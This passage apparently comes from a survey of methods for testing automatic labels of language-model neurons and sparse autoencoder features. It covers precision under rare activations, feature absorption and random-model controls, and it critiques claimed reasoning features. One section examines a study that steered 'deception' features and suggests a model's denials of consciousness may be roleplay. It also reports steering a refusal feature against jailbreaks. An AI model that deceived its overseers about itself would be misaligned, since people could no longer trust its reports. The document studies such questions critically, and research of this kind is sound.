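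Detection and fuzzing miss different errors. For example, a feature might be active on the numbers in recipes. The label "recipes" scores well on detection because it identifies the right passages, even though it names the wrong tokens. The label "numbers" scores well on fuzzing because the marked tokens are numbers, but it scores badly on detection because many inactive passages also contain numbers. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both scores.

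People also rated how well labels described 700 passages for 81 features. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. But the raters judged the labels only against the passages they were shown, so agreement with them doesn't show that a score would catch errors elsewhere in the corpus.

### The most confident labels, tested on purpose-built sentences

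Huang and colleagues built a test that looks for both kinds of error directly. About 1,700 of the GPT-2 XL labels, the top 0.6%, had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and they drew 300 of these at random. For each label they assembled two sets of sentences:

- GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each one in a sentence. If the label is right, the neuron should be active on all of these words.
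- A search through a large corpus found tokens on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them. If the label is right, it should cover them all.

Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it doesn't process text letter by letter, so they used a program to check labels about spelling. They also removed ambiguous cases.

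The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the words their labels covered, and half of their activations were on words the labels didn't cover. The average F1 score, which combines the two measures for each label, was 0.56. Labels assigned to neurons at random scored 0, so GPT-4's labels did contain real information. Labels with higher simulation scores did not do better; the correlation was −0.1. All 300 labels had simulation scores above 0.8, and this narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely, but it is also where users would be most inclined to trust a label.

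Individual cases show how ordinary the errors were:

| Label | Active on | Inactive on | Also active in a sentence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| years, specifically four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | revamping a website |
| color-related words | "violet", "pink" | "magenta" | a woman opening a bakery |
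| reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | "themselves" | "herself" | twisting a doorknob |

The test makes the labels look somewhat worse than they would in ordinary use, for two reasons. First, it counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues had claimed only that a high-scoring label accounts for most of a neuron's *top* activations. Weak activations are often less specific, as they were for the Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues. Second, the lists from GPT-3.5 give rare words the same weight as common ones, so a neuron that is active on the most commonly mentioned colors would lose as much for missing "magenta" as for missing "blue". Even allowing for both, the label "days of the week" is wrong for a neuron that is not active on "Thursday".

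Part of the problem may be that individual neurons are poor units to label. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise a label's concept from 16 neurons with similar labels, and the F1 score rose to 0.73. But a probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so information about these concepts seems to be spread over much of the layer. Huang and colleagues also tested the labels by intervening on the neurons, and the labels did even worse.

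Labels of SAE features can also fail on text written to test them. Besides the "web development instructions" case, *SAEExplainer* describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. The feature was inactive on texts written to fit that label and instead responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, the label would have looked reasonable next to the top examples.

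### When activations are rare

Detection and fuzzing usually use about as many active examples as inactive ones. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each to compare labelling methods, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which follows Neuronpedia's settings, uses 50 of each. This balance makes the test efficient, but it can make a label look far more precise than it is on ordinary text.

Suppose that a label correctly predicts 90% of the cases in which a unit is active and wrongly predicts activity in 1% of the cases in which it is inactive. On a balanced test, the accuracy is the average of 90% and 99%, or 94.5%. Now take a million tokens of ordinary text on which the unit is active once in 1,000 tokens. It is active on 1,000 of them, and the label finds 900. It is inactive on the other 999,000, and the label raises 9,990 false alarms. Only 900 of 10,890 positive predictions are right, or about 8%.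 In general, if $\pi$ is the share of cases in which the unit is active, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

The same label gives very different results as $\pi$ changes:

| Share of cases in which the unit is active | Correct positives per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
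| 3% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 73.6% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A label's usefulness therefore depends on whether the cases are passages or single tokens. If a unit is active on one token in 1,000 and its activations are spread evenly, about 3% of 32-token passages contain one. A label with these error rates is quite useful for finding such passages, but a label with the same error rates on single tokens would be almost useless for finding active tokens. Many SAE features are active much less often. Paulo and colleagues put activating examples at less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for each feature.

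A balanced test is also too small to measure a low false-positive rate. If a unit is active once in 1,000 tokens, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.09% for half of the positive predictions to be right. A label with that rate would produce no false positives on 100 inactive examples about 91% of the time. But a label with a rate of 1%, eleven times as high, would also produce none 37% of the time, or 61% of the time with 50 inactive examples. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes at least several hundred inactive examples, and measuring the lower one takes thousands.

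A label with low precision on ordinary text can still be useful. Inferring from an activation that the concept is present requires high recall, because recall measures the share of the unit's activations that the label accounts for. High precision is needed when using the label to predict which texts will activate the unit. A single accuracy figure from a balanced test does not show whether the label is reliable for either use.

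### Choosing the test examples

Random inactive examples are usually easy to reject. Few random passages contain the word "stop", so the label "the word 'stop'" gives few wrong predictions on them, even if it is wrong about every passage that contains the word. A harder test uses close negatives, which are inactive texts that resemble the active ones. For the "don't stop" neuron, these would be sentences such as "the bus stop is closed", and the broad label would wrongly predict activation on nearly all of them.

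Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select close negatives by their similarity to the activating sentences. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore second meanings, and that close negatives reveal biases in existing methods that easier tests miss. They also replace the single-phrase label with a structured one made up of components, and use a tree-based search to refine it over several rounds. They report that both changes improve the labels.

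Close negatives exaggerate how often a label fails, so they cannot replace random ones. A label that is wrong about every "bus stop" may still be right about 99.9% of ordinary text. Close negatives show where a label fails, but estimating how much text is affected requires a large random sample. Reporting the two results separately makes sense, because the error rate on a combined set depends mainly on the proportion of each kind of negative.

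Active test examples need to be chosen with the same care. Paulo and colleagues compared labels that a model wrote from a feature's top activations with labels written from examples across the whole activation range. Labels from the top activations were concise and better for ruling out inactive text, but they missed more of the weaker activations. Labels from the whole range covered more of these but were sometimes too vague to mean anything. One of their published labels reads "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", with further qualifications. Testing only on top activations would have made the labels written from them look better than they were, so Paulo and colleagues drew ten test examples from each tenth of the range.

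Even with a fixed procedure, chance has a large effect on a single feature's score. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the labelling and scoring of about 250 features in each of two models, changing one choice at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 is perfect, and values around 0 mean that the scores don't distinguish the features.

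| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Random draw of activating examples | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Wording of the label | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Wording of the label | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

On new examples from the same corpus, the ten features with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random selections would. Detection scores averaged over all features were much steadier, ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 for Pythia across four corpora. The low reliability of the rankings may be partly because the features were about equally easy to label, with little lasting difference between them. Still, anyone who picks a feature because its label scored well on one set of examples has little reason to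 expect the same score on the next.

Fuzzing had a more serious flaw, because its scores changed when a label was merely reworded. Paulo and colleagues, however, found good agreement between fuzzing and human ratings. The findings do not directly contradict each other, since the studies used different models and van der Ben and colleagues tested consistency rather than correctness. Even so, the sensitivity to wording makes fuzzing a weak basis for accepting a label without any other test.

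### Feature absorption

A label can describe a feature well but fail on a few words for no apparent reason. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced many such gaps to the way SAEs learn. They studied features for the first letter of a word, because spelling shows unambiguously whether such a feature should be active. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 appears to stand for "starts with S". It is active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". Another feature, 1085, is active on "short" and its variants.

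Chanin and colleagues call this absorption: the feature for "short" has taken over the information that the word starts with S. The sparsity penalty rewards such an arrangement. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. The model's activations on "short" are then $p + c$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features at activation 1, so the penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i$ is $2\lambda$. Suppose that the SAE instead gives the "short" feature the decoder direction

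$$d = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This feature alone rebuilds $p + c$ exactly, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. The "starts with S" feature now has to be inactive on "short", or the SAE would add $p$ twice. It can do this with the encoder weights $p - c$, which give 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short". Training therefore favors a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short".

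Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE learned to turn off the general feature whenever the specific one was present.

In Gemma, feature 1085 still carried the information that "short" starts with S. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to a probe for "starts with S" as that of the main feature, 6510. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting feature 1085 to zero had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect vanished when Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the feature that lies along the probe's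 direction. The label "the word 'short'" is therefore also incomplete, because it omits the first-letter information, which no list of the feature's activating texts would reveal.

Ordinary scores rarely reveal absorption. "Short" is one of thousands of words that begin with S, so missing it barely lowers the score of the label "starts with S" on a random sample. Feature 6510 has an F1 score of 0.81 as a detector of S-words, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that it misses a common one. A test that checks a concept item by item, as Huang and colleagues did with their lists, is more likely to find the omission. Such omissions matter most when someone wants to use a feature to detect something like bias or deception, because the feature may repeatedly miss specific cases rather than random ones.

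Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the number of features or the sparsity did not remove it. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have letter features that were rarely wrong but missed many words, and SAEs with many active features had the opposite problem. Researchers are still working on the cause. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) try to build the hierarchy of general and specific features into the SAE itself. They found that earlier attempts often paired unrelated concepts. Those attempts matched a specific feature to a general one if the specific feature was active only when the general one was.

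### Label scores on random transformers

All of these scores measure whether a phrase predicts a unit's activity. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good score also indicates that the model has learned something. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They also used the models as they were before training. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing and detection.

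In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. But when Heap and colleagues ran a control that fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that repeated words no longer shared a vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that good scores can come from the input text, which is already sparse because most words are absent from most passages. A random network still turns the same token into a similar pattern each time. If the input has the form $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of concepts and $D$ contains their directions, then a random matrix $W$ turns it into $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change but the sparse list stays the same, and an SAE can recover it. Heap and colleagues show with small examples that random networks with ReLUs may even increase the sparsity, but they leave open whether preserving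 the input's sparsity or adding to it matters more in transformers.

Features of random models do differ from those of trained ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $q_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$, the measure is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log_2 q_v$$

A feature that is active only on "short" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models. The labels for random models are thus often correct but trivial. A label such as "the word 'short'" gets a high score because the feature's activations are easy to predict from it.

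There is evidence that SAEs do find learned features in trained models, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smaller models. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, repeated the comparison with Pythia-1B. Label scores were again only slightly higher for the trained model, but most tests that used known concepts clearly favored it. For example, a probe on the residual stream was right 94% of the time in the trained model and 84% in the random one. One test of how selectively features affect such probes favored the random model. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, several researchers think Heap and colleagues' result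 is valid but partly explained by the labeling procedure.

That reply defends SAEs more than it defends the scores. If a labelling procedure gives nearly the same result for a trained and an untrained model, its score cannot show that a unit reflects anything the model learned, even if the unit does.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but made parts of the SAE random. In separate versions, they froze the decoder directions at random values, froze the encoder, or let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from a random start. Labels for these SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. This small difference is weaker evidence against label scores than it appears, because an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when each feature should be active, which is what the label describes. The limit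 on movement was also loose, since a direction could keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start and still reach 0.6 with a direction that training favored. But the result does show that a feature can have a good label even when its decoder direction is arbitrary, and researchers steer by adding that direction to the model.

High scores may be harder to get by chance when they are based on known concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched the features of image SAEs to concepts that people had marked in the images. The matching scores dropped sharply for untrained SAEs and for random activations, while a common monosemanticity score hardly changed. This method cannot test labels for concepts that nobody annotated.

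A low label score doesn't prove that a unit is meaningless. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B with a detection score of only 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. They could not find a simple description of the texts that activate it, but when they activated it themselves, the model produced words associated with reputation.

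## Changing the wording and keeping the concept

Labels such as "reasoning", "deception" or "correcting a mistake" name a process rather than a word or topic. A high detection score is weak evidence for such a label, because a process tends to come with its own vocabulary. For example, models often write "wait" when they begin to correct a calculation, so a unit that responds only to this word is active on many corrections and inactive on most other text.

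A better test varies the process and the wording separately. Take a unit labeled "correcting a mistake" that may only detect the word "wait":

| Text | Corrects a mistake | Contains "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| "7 × 8 is 54. Wait, it is 56." | yes | yes |
| "Wait for the bus at the corner." | no | yes |
| "7 × 8 is 54. Counting again gives 56." | yes | no |
| "The bus leaves at nine." | no | no |

Most texts in ordinary test sets are like the top and bottom rows, where both explanations predict the same activity. A unit responds to the word "wait" if it is active on the close negative "Wait for the bus", and it does not respond to the process without the word if it is inactive on "Counting again gives 56".

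### Picking reasoning features by contrast

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues ran both halves of this test on features that seem to stand for reasoning. The paper first appeared in January 2026 as *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. Two of its authors, Ma and Sojoudi, also wrote the 2025 study on close negatives.

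The main experiments used layers 17, 22 and 27 of two Gemma 3 models and layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Ma and colleagues repeated them on one middle layer in each of three other models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. They chose layers where activations depend less on single tokens than near the input or output, which makes the test of the label "reasoning" fairer.

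They found candidates by contrast, as several earlier studies had done. They took 1,000 texts from a reasoning corpus and 1,000 from the Pile, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. With $\bar a_R$ and $\bar a_N$ as the averages on reasoning and ordinary text and $s$ as the pooled standard deviation, they ranked the features by

$$d = \frac{\bar a_R - \bar a_N}{s}$$

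and kept the top 100. This measure is Cohen's d, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In the main experiments the top 100 averaged between 0.68 and 1.04.

Comparing reasoning text with web text is a crude way to find reasoning features. One reasoning corpus, s1K, contains difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions, so it differs from web text in subject and format as well as in reasoning. The other, General Inquiry, covers questions from many fields. If the comparison found general reasoning features, it should select much the same ones with either corpus, but in the Gemma 3 models only 11 to 32 of the 100 features selected with one corpus were also selected with the other.

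### Inserting the cue words

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens, pairs and triples on which it was most active in the reasoning corpus. They inserted a few of these into ordinary passages in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them or replacing random words. For each way, they computed Cohen's d between 500 passages with insertions and 500 without, and they classified the feature by the largest d.

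| Model | Layers | Features with at least a small effect | Features with at least a medium effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17, 22, 27 | 72% to 90% | 54% to 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17, 22, 27 | 45% to 83% | 29% to 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 59% to 77% | 39% to 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 67% to 83% | 43% to 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 43% to 46% | 10% to 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 43% to 56% | 8% to 20% |

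According to the abstract, 45% to 90% of the features activate after the insertion, which is the range of the small-effect column for the first three models. But a small effect is much less than switching a feature on. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random passage with insertions activates the feature more than a random passage without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The medium-effect column is better evidence that words drive a feature, and in that column the Gemma 2 models look quite different from the others.

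The evidence from the main models is still strong. In 8 of the 14 combinations of model, layer and corpus, inserting a few tokens had a larger average effect than real reasoning text on the same 100 features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, for example, the average effect was 0.89 for the mathematics corpus and 1.41 for ordinary text with insertions. Choosing the best of eight methods for each feature raises the second figure, but if a feature tracks reasoning, three words inserted in a 64-token passage should not have nearly as large an effect as a worked solution.

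Ma and colleagues compared passages with insertions to intact passages, but did not include a control with random words inserted. Putting three tokens in front of the text was the most effective method for about 70% of the features in the one configuration where they examined this, and some of that effect could come from disrupting the text.

### Searching for counterexamples in both directions

Features that showed less than a small effect went on to a harder test, with at most 20 features from each combination. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, received a feature's top tokens and several reasoning passages marked with its activations, and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of text:

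- Texts without reasoning that fit the proposed pattern. One counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
- Paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning passages, with the same meaning in different words. One counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three valid ones of each kind. It then classified the feature as representing reasoning or not.

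None of the 248 features from the main models passed, and Gemini was highly confident about 236 of them. None of the 117 features from the other three models passed either, including the Gemma 2 features that hardly reacted to inserted words. Ma and colleagues report how long the search took for 153 features. Three quarters took one or two rounds, and three used all ten.

One feature from Gemma 3 4B was active on a solution to a problem in which Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away. The writer of the solution says what to examine first and which operation is needed. The feature was also active on a text about stocking an office break room, full of adverbs such as "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly". As a counterexample, Gemini rewrote the sticker solution as a plain statement that subtracting 4 from 7 gives the number left, and the feature was not active on it. Gemini concluded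 that the feature detects a first-person style with adverbs of this kind and words like "first" and "next".

The verdict depends on what counts as reasoning. Another false positive describes packing china, with the plates wrapped separately and the cups cushioned one by one. Someone could fairly call that planning, which is a form of reasoning. Some paraphrases also remove the reasoning along with the original wording. One turned a step-by-step multiplication of 63 by 400 into a general remark that powers of ten make large multiplications simpler. A feature for reasoning in progress should be inactive on that remark, because nothing is being worked out. The sticker example is more convincing, because the rewritten version still solves the problem.

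The procedure also has no positive control. Ma and colleagues did not run the same search on a feature with a well-established label, so nobody knows how often such a label would pass. With up to 50 attempts in each direction, a capable language model might find three exceptions to many labels that are useful in practice. Like close negatives, the search shows where a label fails but not how often it fails on ordinary text. Its results count most strongly against the claim that a single feature responds only to reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to that claim, and leave open that a feature may mix word cues with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning is distributed over many features.

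### Why sparsity can favor a word

Ma and colleagues also offer a reason to expect this outcome. Suppose that a model's activations on a reasoning passage are

$$h = a\,v + r$$

where $v$ is the direction of a cue word such as "wait", which is the same in every passage, and $r$ is everything that differs between passages, such as the phrasing and the choice of steps. Let $r$ have length $b$ and be spread over $n$ directions that are perpendicular to $v$ and to one another. If the spread is even, each direction gets $b/\sqrt{n}$.

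Now give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one entry for each direction. Because the directions are perpendicular, the loss can be minimized for each entry separately. If $x \ge 0$ is the true amount along a direction and $z \ge 0$ is the activation of its entry, the SAE minimizes

$$(x - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $z = x - \lambda/2$, or $z = 0$ if $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Every direction therefore loses the same fixed amount. The cue keeps $a - \lambda/2$, while all of $r$ disappears once $b/\sqrt{n} < \lambda/2$, or

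$$n > \frac{4b^2}{\lambda^2}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue's length shrinks from 1 to 0.8. If $r$ is spread evenly over 4 directions, its length in each shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. Over 100 directions, its length in each is only 0.1 and shrinks to 0, so $r$ is lost entirely even though it was as long as the cue.

In the version that Ma and colleagues analyze, $r$ varies randomly, so a few directions exceed the threshold by chance. They prove that the expected squared length of what survives is at most

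$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

which is about 5% of $b^2$ in the example with 100 directions. A similar result holds for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. The mechanism differs from absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Here the word wins simply because a single entry can represent it.

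The algebra is sound, but in the model all reasoning passages share a direction for the word and none for the rest of the reasoning, and that second assumption is the point in dispute. If a language model had one stable direction for "I am checking an earlier step", that direction would behave exactly like $v$ and the SAE would keep it. So the argument explains why an SAE would miss a process spread over many directions, but it doesn't show that reasoning is such a process. The model also treats the dictionary as given, whereas a real SAE learns its directions and could devote one to any combination that occurs often enough. Ma and colleagues call the model simplified and use it only to motivate the experiments.

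### Earlier reports of reasoning features

Several studies had reported features or directions for reasoning, and some had improved a model's answers by steering with them. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, observed that reasoning models use a characteristic vocabulary and hypothesized that these words mark specific moments of reasoning inside the model. Their ReasonScore ranks features by how strongly they activate on such words compared with other tokens. A feature chosen this way responds to the words by design, so a successful token injection would be unsurprising. Galichin and colleagues need evidence that these features do more than detect and produce the vocabulary.

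In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what share of selected features can control a model's reasoning strategy. For features picked by ReasonScore, the share was 33% in a DeepSeek version of Llama 8B and 27% in Qwen3-8B. For features picked by their effect on the model's output scores for certain words, it was 61% and 52%. Fang, Wang and colleagues designed the second method themselves. Still, the results suggest that a feature's response to reasoning words is a poor guide to its effect, although a substantial minority of the features picked by ReasonScore do have the effect.

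Steering has also produced modest gains in accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* that it improved a DeepSeek version of Llama 8B by 3.34% and 4.80% on two sets of mathematics questions. They found no significant improvement on a third set in any of three models. Steering also made the answers longer.

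Ma and colleagues ran their own small steering study with the top three features from layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B. They added each feature's direction at twice its highest activation on the reasoning corpus and tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Test | No steering | Feature 1053 amplified | Feature 0 amplified | Feature 578 amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
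| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The abstract calls these changes minimal, which is accurate only for feature 578. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so a score of 13.6% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. The steering was probably too strong to show the effect of moderate steering. Results from three features at one strength are weak evidence that amplifying reasoning features doesn't help.

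The two sets of results therefore conflict less than the titles suggest. Ma and colleagues tested the DeepSeek model with the SAE of Galichin and colleagues, but they selected features by contrast with ordinary text rather than by ReasonScore, and they steered a different model that isn't trained specifically for reasoning. Both could be right even about the same features. A feature that represents only the word "wait" could still raise accuracy by making the model write "wait", because the model has learned to recheck its work after that word. Ma and colleagues make this argument and cite earlier work in which simple changes to a model's wording and answer length raised reasoning scores. Settling the matter would require running the injection and paraphrase tests on the exact features that improved accuracy, and comparing steering with adding the cue words to the model's output.

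Narrower labels would make such tests easier to judge. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for particular behaviors, such as testing a hypothesis on an example or returning to an earlier step. Readers can far more easily agree on whether a paraphrase still returns to an earlier step than on whether it still contains reasoning.

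### "Deception" features and claims of experience

A mistaken label matters more when a conclusion about a model's psychology depends on it. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B with SAE features whose labels concerned roleplay or deception, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "Acts of deception and dishonesty". They instructed the model to focus on its own focus and to keep doing so, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly.

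In the main comparison, Berg and colleagues steered with two to four of these features at once, at random strengths between 0.4 and 0.6 in either direction. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of 50 with them amplified. Six features steered one at a time showed the same pattern. Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were roleplay, amplifying deception and roleplay should have produced more of them, and that the result, taken at face value, implies that models may be roleplaying when they deny being conscious. They do not conclude that the model is conscious.

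That argument works only if the features represent deception or roleplay by the model itself. Berg and colleagues made several checks that bear on this:

- They steered with the same features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers was 44% with suppression and 20% with amplification. This fits a label about honesty, but the text gives no score for the unsteered model, so amplification may simply have made the answers worse.
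- They asked for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, to see whether suppression merely weakens what the model learned in safety training. It didn't produce more of such content. Amplification did raise the average toxicity rating from 1.00 to 2.05 on a five-point scale, so the features affect more than honesty.
- They repeated the steering after prompts about Roman history or the concept of consciousness, and with no preparatory prompt. The model made no claims of experience in any of these conditions.

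With the features suppressed, the model did not claim experience after the other prompts, which counts against the idea that suppression makes it claim experience regardless of context. But the model's ordinary denials also remained, which is a problem for the view that denials are roleplay. Berg and colleagues could reply that those denials are true because the model has nothing to report without the self-referential prompt. The steering data cannot distinguish between these readings.

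The October 2025 version of the study reports no test of the labels on text. A unit labeled "acts of deception" might respond to stories about spies, to the vocabulary of lying, or to an assistant that says something false. An injection test would add words such as "cover story" and "misdirection" to a dictionary entry or a film review. The reverse test would use conversations in which an assistant knowingly gives a false answer in neutral language. If the features are active on the film review and inactive on the false answer, they track deception as a subject, and suppressing them provides little evidence about whether the model is being honest.

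The study also reports no steering with random or unrelated features, so it is unclear how unusual the effect is. It also doesn't report how the model answers other yes-or-no questions after the self-referential prompt, such as whether it has a body. If suppression also made the model answer "yes" to those questions, a tendency to agree would explain the result better than honesty.

Another check compares activations without steering. If the model's denials of experience are deceptive, the deception features should be more active while it writes them than while it writes true statements about itself, such as that it is a language model. Berg and colleagues do not report these activations.

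## Steering one unit and comparing the effect with its label

Tests on text can show what a unit responds to, but not how changing the unit's activation affects the model's output. Someone who suppresses an "acts of deception" feature to make a model more honest is assuming that the feature affects how honest the output is. To test that assumption, a researcher has to change the feature's activation while the model runs and compare the resulting output with a prediction.

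### From a label to a prediction

If the label "a unit of measurement comes next" from the first section is correct, ablating the labeled unit should make "minutes" less likely after "bake for 25", and steering with it should make words for units of measurement more likely.

1. Write down the predicted change, with a list of the words that count and the smallest change that would matter.
2. Choose prompts on which the change could appear. For ablation, the unit has to be active on the prompt, because setting an activation of zero to zero changes nothing. For steering, the prompt should leave several continuations open, as "The box holds 40" does.
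3. Run the model on the same prompts with and without the intervention.
4. Compare the change with the prediction, and also measure outputs that should stay the same.

The order matters because steered text is easy to reconcile with a label afterwards. If the label is about measurement and the model starts writing about laboratories, a reader who likes the label can count the text as a match because laboratories involve measuring.

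Researchers cut the fourth step short more often than any other. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* separates three things an intervention should preserve: fluency and unrelated abilities, behaviors closely related to the target, and those related behaviors on a different kind of input. When researchers steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests or to make up less information, the models mostly kept the first two and consistently lost the third.

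Steering an unrelated unit for comparison can also help show whether a side effect is specific to the unit being tested. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), amplifying a refusal feature made the small model Phi-3 Mini harder to trick into harmful answers but lowered its scores on standard benchmarks. Amplifying a philosophy feature also lowered the scores, and in one case the model claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that refusing conflicts with answering well inside the model.

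*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social stereotypes suppressed them in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The aggregate metric hid this difference.

### Why detection and effect can come apart

A unit reads the residual stream through one set of weights and writes to it through another. For an SAE feature, these are the encoder weights $w$ and the decoder direction $d$. Steering with a small coefficient $c$ changes the model's score for a token $v$ by approximately

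$$\Delta s_v \approx c\, g_v \cdot d$$

where $g_v$ is the gradient of that score, meaning how fast it rises as the stream moves in each direction. The encoder weights do not appear in the formula. They determine when the unit is active, while the later layers of the model, through $g_v$, determine what its direction does.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers. The first is high in recipes, and the second raises the score of "minutes", so $g = (0, 1)$ for that token. A feature with $w = (1, 0)$ and $d = (1, 0)$ detects recipes, but steering with it doesn't change the score of "minutes", since $g \cdot d = 0$. Another feature has the same encoder weights but the decoder direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, perhaps because both numbers tended to be high in the recipes used for training. It is active on the same texts, so any reader would give it the same label, but steering with it raises the score of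 "minutes" by $0.6c$.

A neuron's output weights are part of the model, and training shaped them to help predict text, but an SAE's decoder directions are trained only to reconstruct the activations at one layer. They describe what is present in the residual stream when a feature is active, regardless of what later layers do with it.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B with feature 9508 from layer 8, which is active on the word "primary". On the prompt "She saw a", moderate strengths had no recognisable effect, and at a high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". This contradicts a prediction that the model would write "primary" more often, but the label is correct about the input. When steered at a suitable strength with feature 8827 from layer 22, by contrast, the model wrote a fluent sentence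 about a girl whose hair is a mess.

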